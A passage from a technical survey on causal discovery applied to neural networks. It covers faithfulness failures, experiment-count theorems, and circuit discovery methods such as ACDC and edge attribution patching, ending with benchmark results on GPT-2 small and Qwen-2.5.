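They also simulated 10,000 random graphs at each of several densities. For graphs with ten variables and an average of two neighbours per variable, about 70% of the models violated the assumption at λ = 0.001, about 90% at λ = 0.01, and nearly all at λ = 0.1.

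Strong effects can be lost this way as well as weak ones, which makes the failures more serious. Uhler and colleagues tested this by keeping every coefficient at least 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 away from zero. In trees the share of violations fell sharply, because there are no parallel paths to cancel and a product of large coefficients stays fairly large. In rings it fell less. In graphs with many parallel paths it hardly changed, because strong effects can cancel each other just as weak ones can. A transformer's residual stream creates many parallel paths, so this last result is the most worrying one for transformers.

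The percentages depend on the uniform distribution of coefficients, as Uhler and colleagues acknowledge. More coefficients near zero would raise them, and more near −1 or 1 would lower them. The percentages also count a model as a failure if a single conditional correlation falls below the threshold, even if no algorithm would compute it. *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (2026) gives an example in which the only misleading independence appears after conditioning on a common effect of the two variables. By then, the algorithm in that paper has identified the common effect as downstream, so it leaves it out of later conditioning sets and returns the right equivalence class. But excluding unused correlations does not make the PC algorithm reliable in general. When Uhler and colleagues counted only correlations between adjacent variables,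 with conditioning sets of limited size, the share of failures was only slightly lower.

### Systems that cancel by design

The measure-zero argument treats the coefficients as if they were drawn at random, regardless of what the system does. That can be wrong for a system designed to make effects cancel, such as a thermostat. Opening a window lets in cold air and causes the heating to turn up. If the thermostat works well, the room temperature stays the same, so the window appears to have no effect on it.

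Mazaheri and colleagues argue that the same is true of many biological systems. Gene A may promote gene C directly while also acting on gene B, which keeps C's expression stable, so changes in A leave C's expression unchanged. Evolution favours such buffering because it protects the organism from disturbances, and engineers build it into control systems for similar reasons. Mazaheri and colleagues consider cancellation very likely in these settings, even though it is rare among randomly generated models.

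Training also selects parameters by their results. Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights in whatever direction lowers the error, so if two opposing paths lower it together, training will tend to produce them. Nothing in this process favors exact cancellation, but a near cancellation is enough to mislead a test. Opposing effects do occur in transformers, as in the Mary-and-John circuit, which contains heads that lower the score of the right name. How closely such effects balance has to be measured.

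*Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues, 2026) abandons exact independence because no finite sample can distinguish an exact failure of causal faithfulness from an approximate one. It instead assumes that the strength of an observed association limits how strong the causal effect behind it can be, and estimates this unknown limit from earlier randomised trials on similar problems. This suits medicine, where a new trial is expensive. In a neural network, a researcher can usually run the experiment with less effort than it would take to justify the limit.

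### Determinism

Noise matters to these results because causal faithfulness can fail without it, even when no effects cancel. Suppose that in the chain X → A → Y, A = 10·X and Y is A plus noise. The graph implies only that X and Y are independent given A. But when X = 3, A is always 30, and a constant is independent of every other variable. The same holds for any value of X, so Y is also independent of A given X, even though A directly causes Y.

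*Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) describes what the PC algorithm does with such a chain. The algorithm deletes the line between X and Y because they are independent given A, and the line between A and Y because they are independent given X. Y ends up unconnected, although it depends strongly on both X and A.

This happens whenever A is a function of X, but the problem is worse when the function is invertible, such as A = 10·X. Then, as with the copied coin flip, even someone who knows the order of the variables cannot tell from the data whether Y depends on A or on X. If A recorded only whether X was positive, and Y also varied with the size of X, then A alone could not account for Y, and the data would show an arrow from X to Y.

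Every internal activation of a transformer is a function of the prompt, whatever the weights are. The measure-zero theorem for linear models does not apply, because it requires every noise term to have positive variance. Boeken and colleagues do cover deterministic models, but they show only that models violating faithfulness are atypical among all those a graph allows. A network without noise is one of these atypical models, however long it is trained.

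*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a forum post on choosing between circuits, goes further and states that no causal graph over a network's activations can satisfy causal faithfulness. The post offers no proof, but there is a short one for recordings of three or more components in which every component gives a different output on every prompt:

1. Each output identifies the prompt, so any two components are dependent, and the graph must contain at least one arrow.
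2. Given the output of any third component, the two components at the ends of that arrow are constant, and therefore independent.
3. No causal graph implies an independence between two variables that an arrow joins.

By Zhang and Spirtes's definition this violation is detectable, but detecting it does not reveal the graph.

The result of an independence test on activations may depend more on the test than on the wiring. If a researcher conditions on an activation that identifies the prompt, each of its values occurs only once, so there is no group of similar cases to compare. A linear test avoids the need for such groups by subtracting the best linear prediction and correlating what remains, but it can then indicate a dependence that doesn't exist. Suppose A = X³ and Y is A plus noise. X determines A, so A and Y are independent given X. But a linear function of X predicts A imperfectly, and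 the remainder correlates with Y, so the test keeps the edge between A and Y. It would also keep that edge if Y were computed directly from X, as X³ plus noise.

If a researcher records less detail, such as only how strongly one head attends to one word, the rest of the prompt can vary and act as noise. This gives conditional independence tests some variation to measure, but anything the researcher left out can be a hidden common cause. Soares and colleagues describe how near-determinism can conceal one. If U is an unrecorded cause of both X and Y, and X is almost an invertible function of U, then conditioning on X removes nearly all the variation in U. Another variable Z that influences X will then look independent of Y given X, which researchers would ordinarily take as evidence that X and Y have no hidden common cause.

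*Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) reviews several proposed fixes. Scheines and colleagues removed all deterministic variables and looked for the graph among the rest, but in a neural network only the input would be left. Luo added rules for detecting deterministic relations to the independence tests. Mabrouk and colleagues detect them through conditional entropy, a measure of how uncertain one variable remains when others are known. Lemeire and colleagues test whether two variables are information equivalent with respect to a third, meaning that knowing either one is as good as knowing the other. X and A in the chain are equivalent with respect to Y. But if every activation identifies the prompt, then any two components are equivalent with respect to any third, so the test gives the same result for every pair. According to the review,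 all these methods can determine the graph only up to an equivalence class, and they do not allow for hidden common causes.

Grouping variables can help when the determinism is between variables in the same group. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) discusses climate data in which neighbouring grid points are almost copies of one another. Causal faithfulness fails among the individual points but can still hold between regions, each treated as one vector. Treating a head's output as a single node similarly keeps dependencies among the numbers inside it out of the graph, but the output is still a function of the head's inputs from earlier layers.

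The forum post recommends factored space models, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2024. These models describe every variable as a function of independent background factors, and two variables are structurally independent if they depend on separate factors. The models can handle deterministic variables. In a transformer, however, the only available factors are the choices that went into the prompt. The method could show that two heads respond to different parts of a sentence, but it could not distinguish two heads that both depend on the whole sentence, whether or not one uses the other's output.

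## How many interventions fix a causal graph

Even when causal faithfulness holds, observation alone may not determine the direction of every arrow. Experiments can determine the remaining directions, and a series of theorems gives the number of experiments needed. Most of these theorems still assume causal faithfulness, but a recent one replaces it with an assumption that still holds when the effects along different paths cancel out.

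### What one experiment shows

X → Z → Y, X ← Z → Y and X ← Z ← Y imply the same independences. Eberhardt points out that randomising the middle variable tells them apart. Setting Z by coin flip cuts the arrows into it, so the three graphs now predict different data:

- Under X → Z → Y, Z is independent of X but not of Y.
- Under X ← Z → Y, Z is dependent on both.
- Under X ← Z ← Y, Z is independent of Y but not of X.

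Randomising X would be less useful. It would show whether X → Z → Y is the true graph, but if it isn't, the experiment wouldn't distinguish between the other two.

Suppose an experimenter randomises X₁ and finds that X₂ is independent of it. Either X₂ causes X₁ and the experiment has cut that arrow, or no arrow joins them. *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes of Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Hauser and Bühlmann, 2011) uses this example to show why observational data remain useful. Without intervention, X₁ and X₂ are dependent exactly when an arrow joins them.

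Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, a paper first presented in 2005, turned this into a way of counting. For any pair of variables, an experiment is

- a directional test if it randomises exactly one of them,
- an adjacency test if it randomises neither,
- a zero-information test if it randomises both.

In the worst case, each pair of variables needs either one directional test and one adjacency test, or two directional tests, each randomising a different variable.

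### Interventional Markov equivalence

Hauser and Bühlmann extended the idea of a Markov equivalence class to any list of experiments, counting passive observation as an experiment that sets no variables. A causal graph allows certain combinations of probability distributions, with one distribution per experiment. Variables that the experimenter sets lose their incoming arrows, and every other variable keeps the same distribution given its parents from one experiment to the next. Two graphs are interventionally Markov equivalent for a given list if they allow exactly the same combinations.

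There is a simple test for this, provided that each variable is left alone in at least one experiment. Two graphs are then equivalent exactly when

1. they have the same adjacencies and the same unshielded colliders, and
2. for every experiment, they still have the same adjacencies after the arrows into the set variables are gone.

The first condition is the Verma–Pearl criterion, so experiments can split an observational class but never merge two. To see what the second adds, suppose one graph contains A → B and the other contains B → A. An experiment that sets only B removes the arrow from the first graph but not the second, so it distinguishes them. An experiment that sets both variables removes the arrow from both graphs, and one that sets neither leaves it in both. An experiment therefore identifies the direction of only those edges with exactly one end among the variables it sets, and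 it does so for all of them.

The six fully connected graphs on A, B and C, one for each ordering, form a single observational class. Setting A reveals the directions of the edges A – B and A – C. If A lies between B and C in the ordering, the graph is unique, because the B – C edge can point only one way without creating a cycle. If A comes first or last, two graphs remain. One experiment therefore splits the class of six into two classes of two and two classes of one.

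Hauser and Bühlmann assume throughout that every combination of values has positive probability density. A transformer's recorded activations do not satisfy this assumption. Hauser and Bühlmann conjecture, but do not prove, that the criterion also holds without it.

### Eight variables, four experiments

Eberhardt and colleagues proved that ⌊log₂ N⌋ + 1 experiments (⌊ ⌋ means rounding down) are enough to determine any causal graph on N variables, if each experiment can randomise any number of variables at once. They also proved that fewer are not enough in the worst case. A million variables would take 20 experiments.

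The construction gives every variable a different binary number and uses one experiment for each digit. Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer (2013), in *Experiment Selection for Causal Discovery*, trace the idea to work by the mathematician Alfréd Rényi in 1961. For eight variables, three digits are enough:

| Variable | Binary code | Experiments that set it |
|---|---|---|
| V₀ | 000 | none |
| V₁ | 001 | 3 |
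| V₂ | 010 | 2 |
| V₃ | 011 | 2 and 3 |
| V₄ | 100 | 1 |
| V₅ | 101 | 1 and 3 |
| V₆ | 110 | 1 and 2 |
| V₇ | 111 | 1, 2 and 3 |

Any two codes differ in at least one digit, so every pair gets a directional test. Most pairs also get the required second test. For example, experiment 1 sets V₅ but not V₂, and experiment 2 sets V₂ but not V₅. For V₁ and V₃, experiment 2 provides the directional test and experiment 1 provides the adjacency test.

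The exception is V₇, which all three experiments set. If V₀ never responds to V₇, the experimenter cannot tell whether V₀ causes V₇ or no arrow joins them. A fourth run, in which the experimenter sets no variables, resolves this for V₇ paired with any other variable. With only V₀ to V₆, the fourth run is unnecessary, which is why the formula gives three experiments for seven variables and four for eight.

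The worst case is a fully connected graph. An experiment that sets K of the N variables directs only the edges between those K and the rest. If all K come last in the causal order, acyclicity directs no further edges. One of the two groups contains at least half the variables, and every edge inside it is still undirected. Each experiment can at best halve the largest unresolved group, so separating all N variables takes at least log₂ N experiments.

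The first three experiments above each set four variables at once. If the experimenter can set only one at a time, the worst case rises to N − 1 experiments, or seven for eight variables, and choosing each experiment in the light of earlier results does not lower it. For a limit of k variables per experiment, with k below N/2, Eberhardt and colleagues give

(N/k − 1) + (N/2k) · log₂ k

This comes to five experiments for eight variables set at most two at a time. Their theorem also states that fewer experiments can't suffice in the worst case, which is false for some values. For 16 variables set four at a time, the formula gives seven, but a construction by Hyttinen and colleagues needs only six. It leaves one variable unset, sets six variables in one experiment each, and sets nine in two experiments each, with a different pair of experiments for each of the nine. These 24 settings can be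 spread evenly, four per experiment. Every pair of variables then gets a directional test and an adjacency test.

### The assumptions behind the count

The logarithmic bound depends on all of the following:

- The causal graph has no cycles.
- No unmeasured variable causes two of the measured ones.
- Nobody selected the sample by a criterion that depends on the variables.
- All the data come from a single causal graph, not from a mixture of systems with different graphs.
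- The causal Markov condition and causal faithfulness hold in every experiment, not only under passive observation.
- The experimenter knows every conditional independence exactly, as if from unlimited data.
- The experimenter can set every variable, in any combination.
- The interventions are hard. They randomise the chosen variables independently of one another, give every combination of their values a positive probability, and leave all other equations unchanged.
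- Nothing is known about the graph beforehand. Prior knowledge can reduce the number of experiments required.

Soares and colleagues think the requirement that every variable can be set is hard to defend in many applications, because real data often include variables with no well-defined intervention. Nobody can set a patient's age, for example. In a neural network, however, a researcher can overwrite any activation.

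Hyttinen and colleagues describe a result that assumes a linear model but allows cycles, hidden common causes and violations of causal faithfulness. It requires that, for each ordered pair of variables, some experiment sets the first and leaves the second alone. The list of experiments that set one variable therefore can't contain another variable's whole list. In the table above, V₃'s list contains V₁'s, so those three experiments don't meet the condition. K experiments can handle at most as many variables as there are ways to choose ⌊K/2⌋ items from K, which is achieved by setting each variable in a different combination of ⌊K/2⌋ experiments. Four experiments cover six variables and five cover ten, so eight variables need five experiments. For 100 variables, this stronger condition requires nine experiments, while seven are enough to give every pair a directional test.

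### After observation, the largest clique sets the number

Observation usually directs some edges before any experiment begins. Eberhardt conjectured in 2008 that, once the Markov equivalence class is known, log₂ c experiments, rounded up, are enough and in the worst case necessary, where c is the size of the largest clique (a group of variables that are all adjacent to one another). Hu, Li and Vetta, in *Randomized Experimental Design for Causal Graph Discovery*, report that Hauser and Bühlmann later proved a slightly stronger version, which counts only cliques made of edges that observation has left undirected.

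The proof uses binary codes again, but variables can now share a code if no undirected edge joins them. Assigning codes is then the same problem as colouring the variables so that neighbours get different colours. c colours are always enough for the graph of edges that observation leaves undirected.

In a chain of eight variables without any collider, the largest clique has two members, and one experiment that sets every second variable directs all seven edges. An experimenter who could set only one variable at a time would do best to start in the middle, and would need about log₂ N experiments for a chain of N variables, which is three here. *Optimal Experiment Design for Causal Discovery from Fixed Number of Experiments* (Ghassami, Salehkaleybar and Kiyavash, 2017) shows that randomising the root of a tree without colliders directs every edge, because all the arrows must point away from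 it. The experimenter does not know which variable is the root, so finishing in one such experiment takes luck.

Hu and colleagues argue that these worst cases are too pessimistic, because they assume an adversary who knows the list of experiments and chooses the graph to defeat it. Suppose the experimenter decides by coin flip whether to set each variable. In a fully connected graph, this divides the causal order into runs of consecutive variables that are either all set or all left alone. The experiment and acyclicity together determine the direction of every edge between different runs. The longest run very probably contains only about log N variables, so the expected total number of experiments grows no faster than log log N. For typical random graphs, the expected number does not grow with N, and in their simulations one or two experiments were usually enough for 15,000 variables.

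### Interventions without causal faithfulness

Schemes based on equivalence classes use independence tests to find the edges and experiments only to direct them. Mazaheri and colleagues use experiments to find the edges as well, which lets them drop the assumption of causal faithfulness without assuming linearity.

The *change set* of an intervention contains every variable whose distribution the intervention changes. If the experimenter has already set some variables B and then also sets variables A, the *conditional change set* contains every variable whose distribution changes when A is added.

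A variable C is a *most immediate child* of A if the arrow A → C is the only directed path from A to C. Every variable with children has at least one. The child that comes first in the causal order qualifies, because any other path to it would pass through an earlier child.

*Intervention-immediacy faithfulness* is the assumption that setting a variable always changes the distributions of its most immediate children. Only one path leads from the variable to each of these children, so no second path can cancel the effect. The assumption must also hold after the experimenter has set any group of other variables, which blocks the paths through them and can turn an ordinary child into a most immediate one.

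If the experimenter can set any number of variables at once, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Set each variable on its own, and draw an arrow from it to everything that changes.
2. Wherever a chain of arrows leads from one variable to another, add a direct arrow between them. The result is the *transitive closure* of the true graph, in which every variable has an arrow to everything downstream of it.
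3. Go through the variables in causal order. To test an arrow A → C, set all the other remaining parents of C, then set A as well. Delete the arrow if C does not change.

The first step takes N experiments. The third takes at most a number proportional to N², and some of these experiments may set N − 1 variables at once. Mazaheri and colleagues prove that the algorithm recovers the true graph when there are no hidden common causes or cycles.

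They do not work through the algorithm on the cancelling model X₂ = 2·X₁ + noise, X₃ = −2·X₁ + X₂ + noise, but it can be done by hand. Setting X₁ changes X₂ but not X₃. Setting X₂ changes X₃, and setting X₃ changes neither of the others. The first step therefore finds X₁ → X₂ → X₃, and the second adds X₁ → X₃. In the third step, X₃ still responds to X₁ when X₂ is held fixed, so X₁ → X₃ stays. The other two arrows also pass their tests, so the result is the true graph. If X₁ had influenced X₃ only through X₂, the first two steps would have produced the same three arrows, but the third would have deleted X₁ → X₃.

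For linear models with unit noise, Mazaheri and colleagues also compare the strength of the two assumptions. A version of their assumption with threshold λ, stated for changes in the mean, requires only that every coefficient be at least λ in size. Sums and products of coefficients along different paths do not matter. In the ten-variable graph with eight parallel paths, where more than 99.99% of models violate strong causal faithfulness at λ = 0.01, there are 16 arrows, and only about 15% of models have a coefficient smaller than 0.01. (The comparison is rough because one threshold applies to correlations and the other to coefficients.)

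The assumption can fail even without cancelling paths. The bell whose ringing depends on whether two coins match is a most immediate child of each coin, but setting either coin alone does not change how often it rings. The first step would find no arrows, and the third would have nothing to test. Redundancy, where either of two components is enough to produce an output, causes the same problem. This limitation is serious for neural networks, where researchers have reason to expect both redundancy and interactions between components.

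Mazaheri and colleagues tested the method on 30 random graphs with ten variables and about 25 arrows each. When interventions shifted a variable by ten standard deviations of the noise, the unrestricted version made about four errors per graph. With shifts of one standard deviation, it did no better than methods based on independence tests. In a second simulation, with all coefficients between −0.1 and 0.1, those methods made 15 to 19 errors, while the new method made four or five with the largest shifts. Mazaheri and colleagues attribute the gap to cancellation. But effects this small are hard to detect in 1,000 observations even without cancellation, so the simulation does not show how much of the gap it caused. The new method could also request extra experiments that the other methods did not receive.

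### When only a few variables can be set together

An experimenter can test A → C by blocking every indirect path from A to C, without setting all the other parents of C. For a pair of variables with no arrow between them, the smallest number of variables needed to block every path equals the largest number of directed paths that share no intermediate variable. Mazaheri and colleagues write κ for the largest such number over all pairs without an arrow. They prove in their second theorem that experiments on up to κ + 1 variables at once are enough to recover the graph, because the experimenter sets at most κ blocking variables and A itself. The number of experiments is still on the order of N².

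Suppose A influences D only through B and through C:

A → B → D and A → C → D

Blocking both paths from A to D requires setting B and C, so κ is 2. Showing that no arrow runs directly from A to D requires setting A, B and C together. An experimenter who can set only two variables at once can set A and block one path, but A will still affect D through the other.

Experiments on k or fewer variables determine a causal graph only up to its *k-robust transitive closure*, so they cannot distinguish between graphs that share the same closure. To construct the closure, take the true graph and add an arrow, in causal order, between any two variables that cannot be separated by blocking fewer than k others. With k = 1 this is the ordinary transitive closure, so single-variable experiments cannot distinguish A → B → C from the same graph with an extra arrow A → C. Increasing k removes more of the false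 arrows. Independence tests on passive data can sometimes remove the rest, but those tests are unreliable in a deterministic network.

The theorems do not cover hidden common causes. They also require hard interventions, because a soft intervention on a blocking variable would leave the path through it open.

### The count for GPT-2 small

None of these papers applies its theorems to a neural network, so the following figures are an extrapolation. They treat GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks as 156 variables. They assume that a researcher uses a single prompt, because a varying prompt would be a common cause of all the variables, and adds independent noise to every component. They also assume that causal faithfulness holds and that the order of the layers is unknown.

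| What the researcher can do | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Set one component at a time | 155 |
| Set up to 12 components at a time | 26 |
| Set any number of components at once | 8 |
| Set any number at once, after passive observation | 1 |

The number eight comes from the binary codes, since seven digits allow only 128 codes and eight allow 256. The number 26 comes from a construction by Shanmugam and colleagues that *Design of Experiment for Discovering Directed Mixed Graph* (2025) reproduces. Twenty-six interventions are enough, but fewer may also work.

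The last row follows from the clique result. Two heads in the same layer have no edge between them, so they form an unshielded collider at every later component, and observational data are enough to direct all edges out of heads. Most edges out of MLP blocks can then be directed too, because the opposite direction would create a cycle. Only the edges from each MLP block to the 12 heads of the next layer, 132 in all, remain undirected. No three components are all joined to one another by these edges, so the largest undirected clique has two members. One experiment that sets the first 11 MLP blocks together directs all the remaining edges.

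But these experiments would recover the wiring, which has 11,298 edges among the 156 components. The architecture already specifies every edge, so in practice even the single experiment is unnecessary.

The theorem about κ seems more relevant, because it concerns which edges exist. In the full wiring, the only pairs without an edge are heads in the same layer. No directed path connects them, so κ is zero, and setting one component at a time would be enough. A sparser graph is harder to confirm. If a head in the first layer has no direct influence on the last MLP block, a researcher can confirm this only by blocking every indirect route. Each of the 143 components computed between them can read the head's output from the residual stream and pass on its influence. Each provides a separate path, so κ is at least 143, and the test has to set 144 components at once. For two heads that are two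 layers apart, 14 components provide such paths.

κ would be small if most of the other edges were truly absent. But an edge that a researcher leaves out of a sparse graph as negligible is still there in the network and can still carry part of the effect. With a low limit on the number of components set together, nearly all the false edges would therefore remain.

Such a limit is an obstacle in a biology laboratory, but overwriting 144 activations in a network is hardly more difficult than overwriting one. The unrestricted algorithm would need 156 single settings and then one test for each of the 11,298 edges, each resembling path patching along a single edge. But almost every test would find some change, so the algorithm would return the full wiring again. To obtain a circuit, researchers have to choose a behaviour and decide how large an edge's effect on it must be for the edge to count.

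## Circuit discovery as choosing a subgraph of a known graph

A circuit discovery algorithm, unlike a causal discovery algorithm, starts with a known graph. It has to find which edges a researcher can ablate without changing a chosen behaviour on a chosen set of prompts.

### The selection problem

Suppose G is the computation graph and C is a candidate circuit. To run C on a prompt x, a researcher lets the edges in C carry their current values and fixes every other edge to the value it has on a corrupted prompt x′. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, define a circuit's output C(x, x′) in this way. The problem is then to find a C with few edges for which

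average over prompts of D(G(x), C(x, x′)) ≤ ε

D measures how much two outputs differ. It can be the change in logit difference, or the KL divergence, which compares two whole probability distributions over the next token and is zero only when they are identical.

If the error tolerance ε were 0, the chosen subgraph would be close to the full graph, so a sparse circuit exists only because the researcher allows some error. The circuit approximates the network for one behaviour, and the network's true causal graph is still G.

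The other choices also affect which edges survive. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB* that the corrupted prompt partly defines the task. If it swaps a name for a random one, the circuit explains why the model prefers the right name to a random name, which is narrower than explaining why it produces the name at all. The type of ablation matters too. On two tiny transformers built to run a known program, Conmy and colleagues' algorithm did poorly with activations from corrupted prompts but recovered the whole circuit with zeros. With logit difference as the metric, the algorithm missed the heads that lower the right answer's score on the Mary-and-John task, and with KL divergence it found them only at very small thresholds.

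The number of edges depends on how many inputs each attention head is given. With one input per head, GPT-2 small has 11,611 edges. Many circuit algorithms use three, one each for the head's queries, keys and values, because the head computes these with separate weights. Queries and keys determine where the head attends, and values determine what it copies. With three inputs per head, the network has 32,491 edges, the count in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026).

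### Patching a single edge

In ordinary causal discovery, setting a variable changes the input to all its children. Suppressing a gene, for example, affects every gene it regulates, and an experimenter can rarely make just one of those genes respond as if the regulator had changed.

Patching a single edge is easy in a transformer because a component's input is the sum of earlier components' outputs. To patch the edge from u to v, the researcher subtracts u's clean output from v's input and adds u's corrupted output. Every other component that reads from u still receives its clean output, and everything after v is recomputed. In terms of structural causal models, this replaces one argument of v's equation with a constant and leaves the others unchanged.

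In the cancelling model X₂ = 2·X₁ + noise, X₃ = −2·X₁ + X₂ + noise, testing the two edges out of X₁ separately reveals both. Raising X₁ by 1 only in the equation for X₃ lowers X₃ by 2, and raising it by 1 only in the equation for X₂ raises X₃ by 2. Removing both edges together would leave X₃ unchanged, so testing them only as a pair would make both seem unnecessary.

### Pruning edges one at a time

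The algorithm that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023 is called ACDC, for Automatic Circuit DisCovery. It automates what researchers had been doing by hand:

1. Start with the full computation graph and choose a threshold τ.
2. Go through the components from the output back to the input.
3. For each edge into the current component, remove it provisionally by patching in the corrupted value.
4. If this raises the KL divergence from the full model by less than τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise, put it back.

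Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 belonged to the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand, and they covered all five types of component in it. The reference circuit for the Mary-and-John task, also found by hand, is much larger, with 1,041 edges.

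The threshold applies to each removal separately, so the errors can add up. If ACDC removes 30,000 edges, the final divergence can approach 30,000·τ in the worst case. ACDC accounts for some interactions because it tests each edge in a network that already lacks the edges removed earlier. But this makes the result depend on the order of the tests, and in one of Conmy and colleagues' experiments, a different order changed it.

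### Scoring every edge from a gradient

ACDC needs a forward pass for every edge it tests. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ablating every edge directly is feasible for GPT-2 but not for larger models with about a million edges.

Edge attribution patching, or EAP, estimates all the effects at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), who introduced it in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, approximate the effect of patching an edge by a first-order Taylor expansion:

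score(u → v) = (u's corrupted output − u's clean output) · (gradient of the metric with respect to v's input)

The dot denotes an inner product, and the gradient comes from the clean run. One forward pass on each prompt gives every output difference, and one backward pass gives every gradient. Scoring each edge then takes one inner product. The researcher ranks the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keeps the top k.

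EAP matched circuits found by hand better than ACDC did on two of the three tasks that Syed and colleagues tried, though they warn that these reference circuits are themselves imperfect. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept worked better than EAP alone. EAP's scores are poor estimates of the exact patching effects. In a small model that completes Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects and were on average about twice as large. EAP may still find circuits well because it only needs to rank roughly the right edges near the top.

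A first-order estimate fails when the metric is KL divergence from the clean output, because every score is zero. The divergence is zero on the clean run and can't be negative, so the clean run is a minimum and every gradient there is zero.

EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the single gradient with an average. It moves the input in small steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one and computes the gradient at each step. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, write the score of one activation a as

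[a(clean) − a(corrupted)] × average of ∂(metric)/∂a along the way

This also solves the problem with KL divergence, because the gradient can be nonzero away from the clean end. Mueller and colleagues use five steps, so the method still needs little compute, and the amount does not grow with the number of edges.

Wu and colleagues criticize the average for weighting every gradient equally, even though an activation may move much more in some steps than in others. Suppose the input x goes from 0 to 1 and two branches add to the output. The first computes y = x² and adds y², so patching it changes the output by 1. The second adds 0.9·x, so patching it changes the output by 0.9. Integrated gradients gives the first branch 2/3 and the second 0.9, which reverses their order. Wu and colleagues instead use a score called conductance, which weights each gradient by how far the activation moves in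 that step and gives 1 and 0.9. They prove that conductance always ranks separate branches of a sum by their patching effects, and that integrated gradients can fail to. The theorem does not cover branches that interact. In their experiments, the conductance version matched EAP-IG on circuit faithfulness, and its choice of edges was equally or more consistent across samples of prompts.

All these methods need a corrupted prompt for each clean one. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that such pairs are easy to write for tasks built from templates and much harder for natural text or behaviour that takes several steps.

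### Learning which edges to keep

A third family of methods gives every edge a mask between 0 and 1 and trains the masks by gradient descent while the network's weights stay fixed. A mask of 1 leaves the edge intact and a mask of 0 ablates it. The training objective rewards outputs close to the full model's and penalises the number of edges kept. After training, the researcher rounds each mask to 0 or 1.

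DiscoGP, from Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, masks individual weights as well as edges. For each mask it learns a number l and computes

s = sigmoid((l + random noise) / temperature)

The edge stays if s is above 0.5. The noise makes training try different combinations. The hard cut at 0.5 has no useful gradient, so the gradient passes through s instead. DiscoGP has three training goals: the circuit should give the same answer as the full model, the rest of the network should perform at chance without the circuit, and few weights and edges should remain.

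DiscoGP replaces removed parts with zeros rather than with activations from other prompts, which Yu and colleagues argue still carry information about the task. They report that circuits from earlier work fall to nearly random performance when everything outside them is set to zero. That is a harsh test for a circuit selected with a different ablation.

Masks allow edges to be evaluated together, but gradient descent can settle on a combination that is not the best. *IBCircuit* (2026) trains soft masks with an information bottleneck, an objective that limits how much information passes through the components. It recovered the components researchers had found by hand in the Mary-and-John circuit better than ACDC did, but did worse on the year-completion task.

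### What each method assumes about interactions

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) defines the interaction between two edges as the effect of patching both minus the sum of the effects of patching each alone. Two small examples show how the algorithms handle it. Let edges A and B both carry 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. In the first example the output is 1 if A *or* B is 1, so the edges are redundant. In the second it is 1 only if A *and* B are 1. Patching both edges lowers the output by 1 in either case. Taking A + B − AB as the formula for "or" and AB as the formula for "and" gives these results:

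| Method | A or B | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each edge | 0 for each | 1 for each |
| EAP | 0 for each | 1 for each |
| EAP-IG | ½ for each | ½ for each |
| ACDC | Drops the first edge it tests, keeps the other | Keeps both |
| Learned masks, if training succeeds | Keep one edge | Keep both |

Exact patching and EAP score edges as if they contributed independently. They rank the redundant edges last, so a circuit built from the top scores may omit both edges and fail. EAP-IG finds the redundant edges because it moves the whole input towards the corrupted prompt, which weakens A and B together. But it gives the same scores in both examples, so its ranking doesn't show whether the circuit needs one edge or two.

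Such interactions are large in real circuits. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ablated eleven heads that write the answer in the Mary-and-John task, some of which act as backups for others. Ablating them one at a time lowered the model's margin for the right name by a total of 0.67, but ablating them together lowered it by 1.30. For a random set of the same size, the sum of the separate effects was close to the joint effect.

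### How the methods rank

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares methods by the circuits they produce at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. At each size, Mueller and colleagues measure circuit faithfulness as the share of the full model's logit difference that the circuit recovers, so the full model scores 1. They summarise the curve of faithfulness against size with two scores, CPR and CMD. CPR is the area under the curve, so it is higher when circuits do the task well. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so it increases when circuits do either better or worse than the full model.

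The benchmark also includes a small network that Mueller and colleagues trained to implement a known circuit. For this network, the score is the chance that a method ranks a random circuit edge above a random edge outside the circuit.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results for eight further methods from three teams. The table gives CMD (lower is better) in every column except the last, where higher is better. The first two columns use the Mary-and-John task.

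| Method | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, varying the inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, varying the activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Learned edge masks | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
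| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Ensemble of EAP variants and learned masks (2025) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | – |
| EAP-IG with unstable edges filtered out (2025) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | – |

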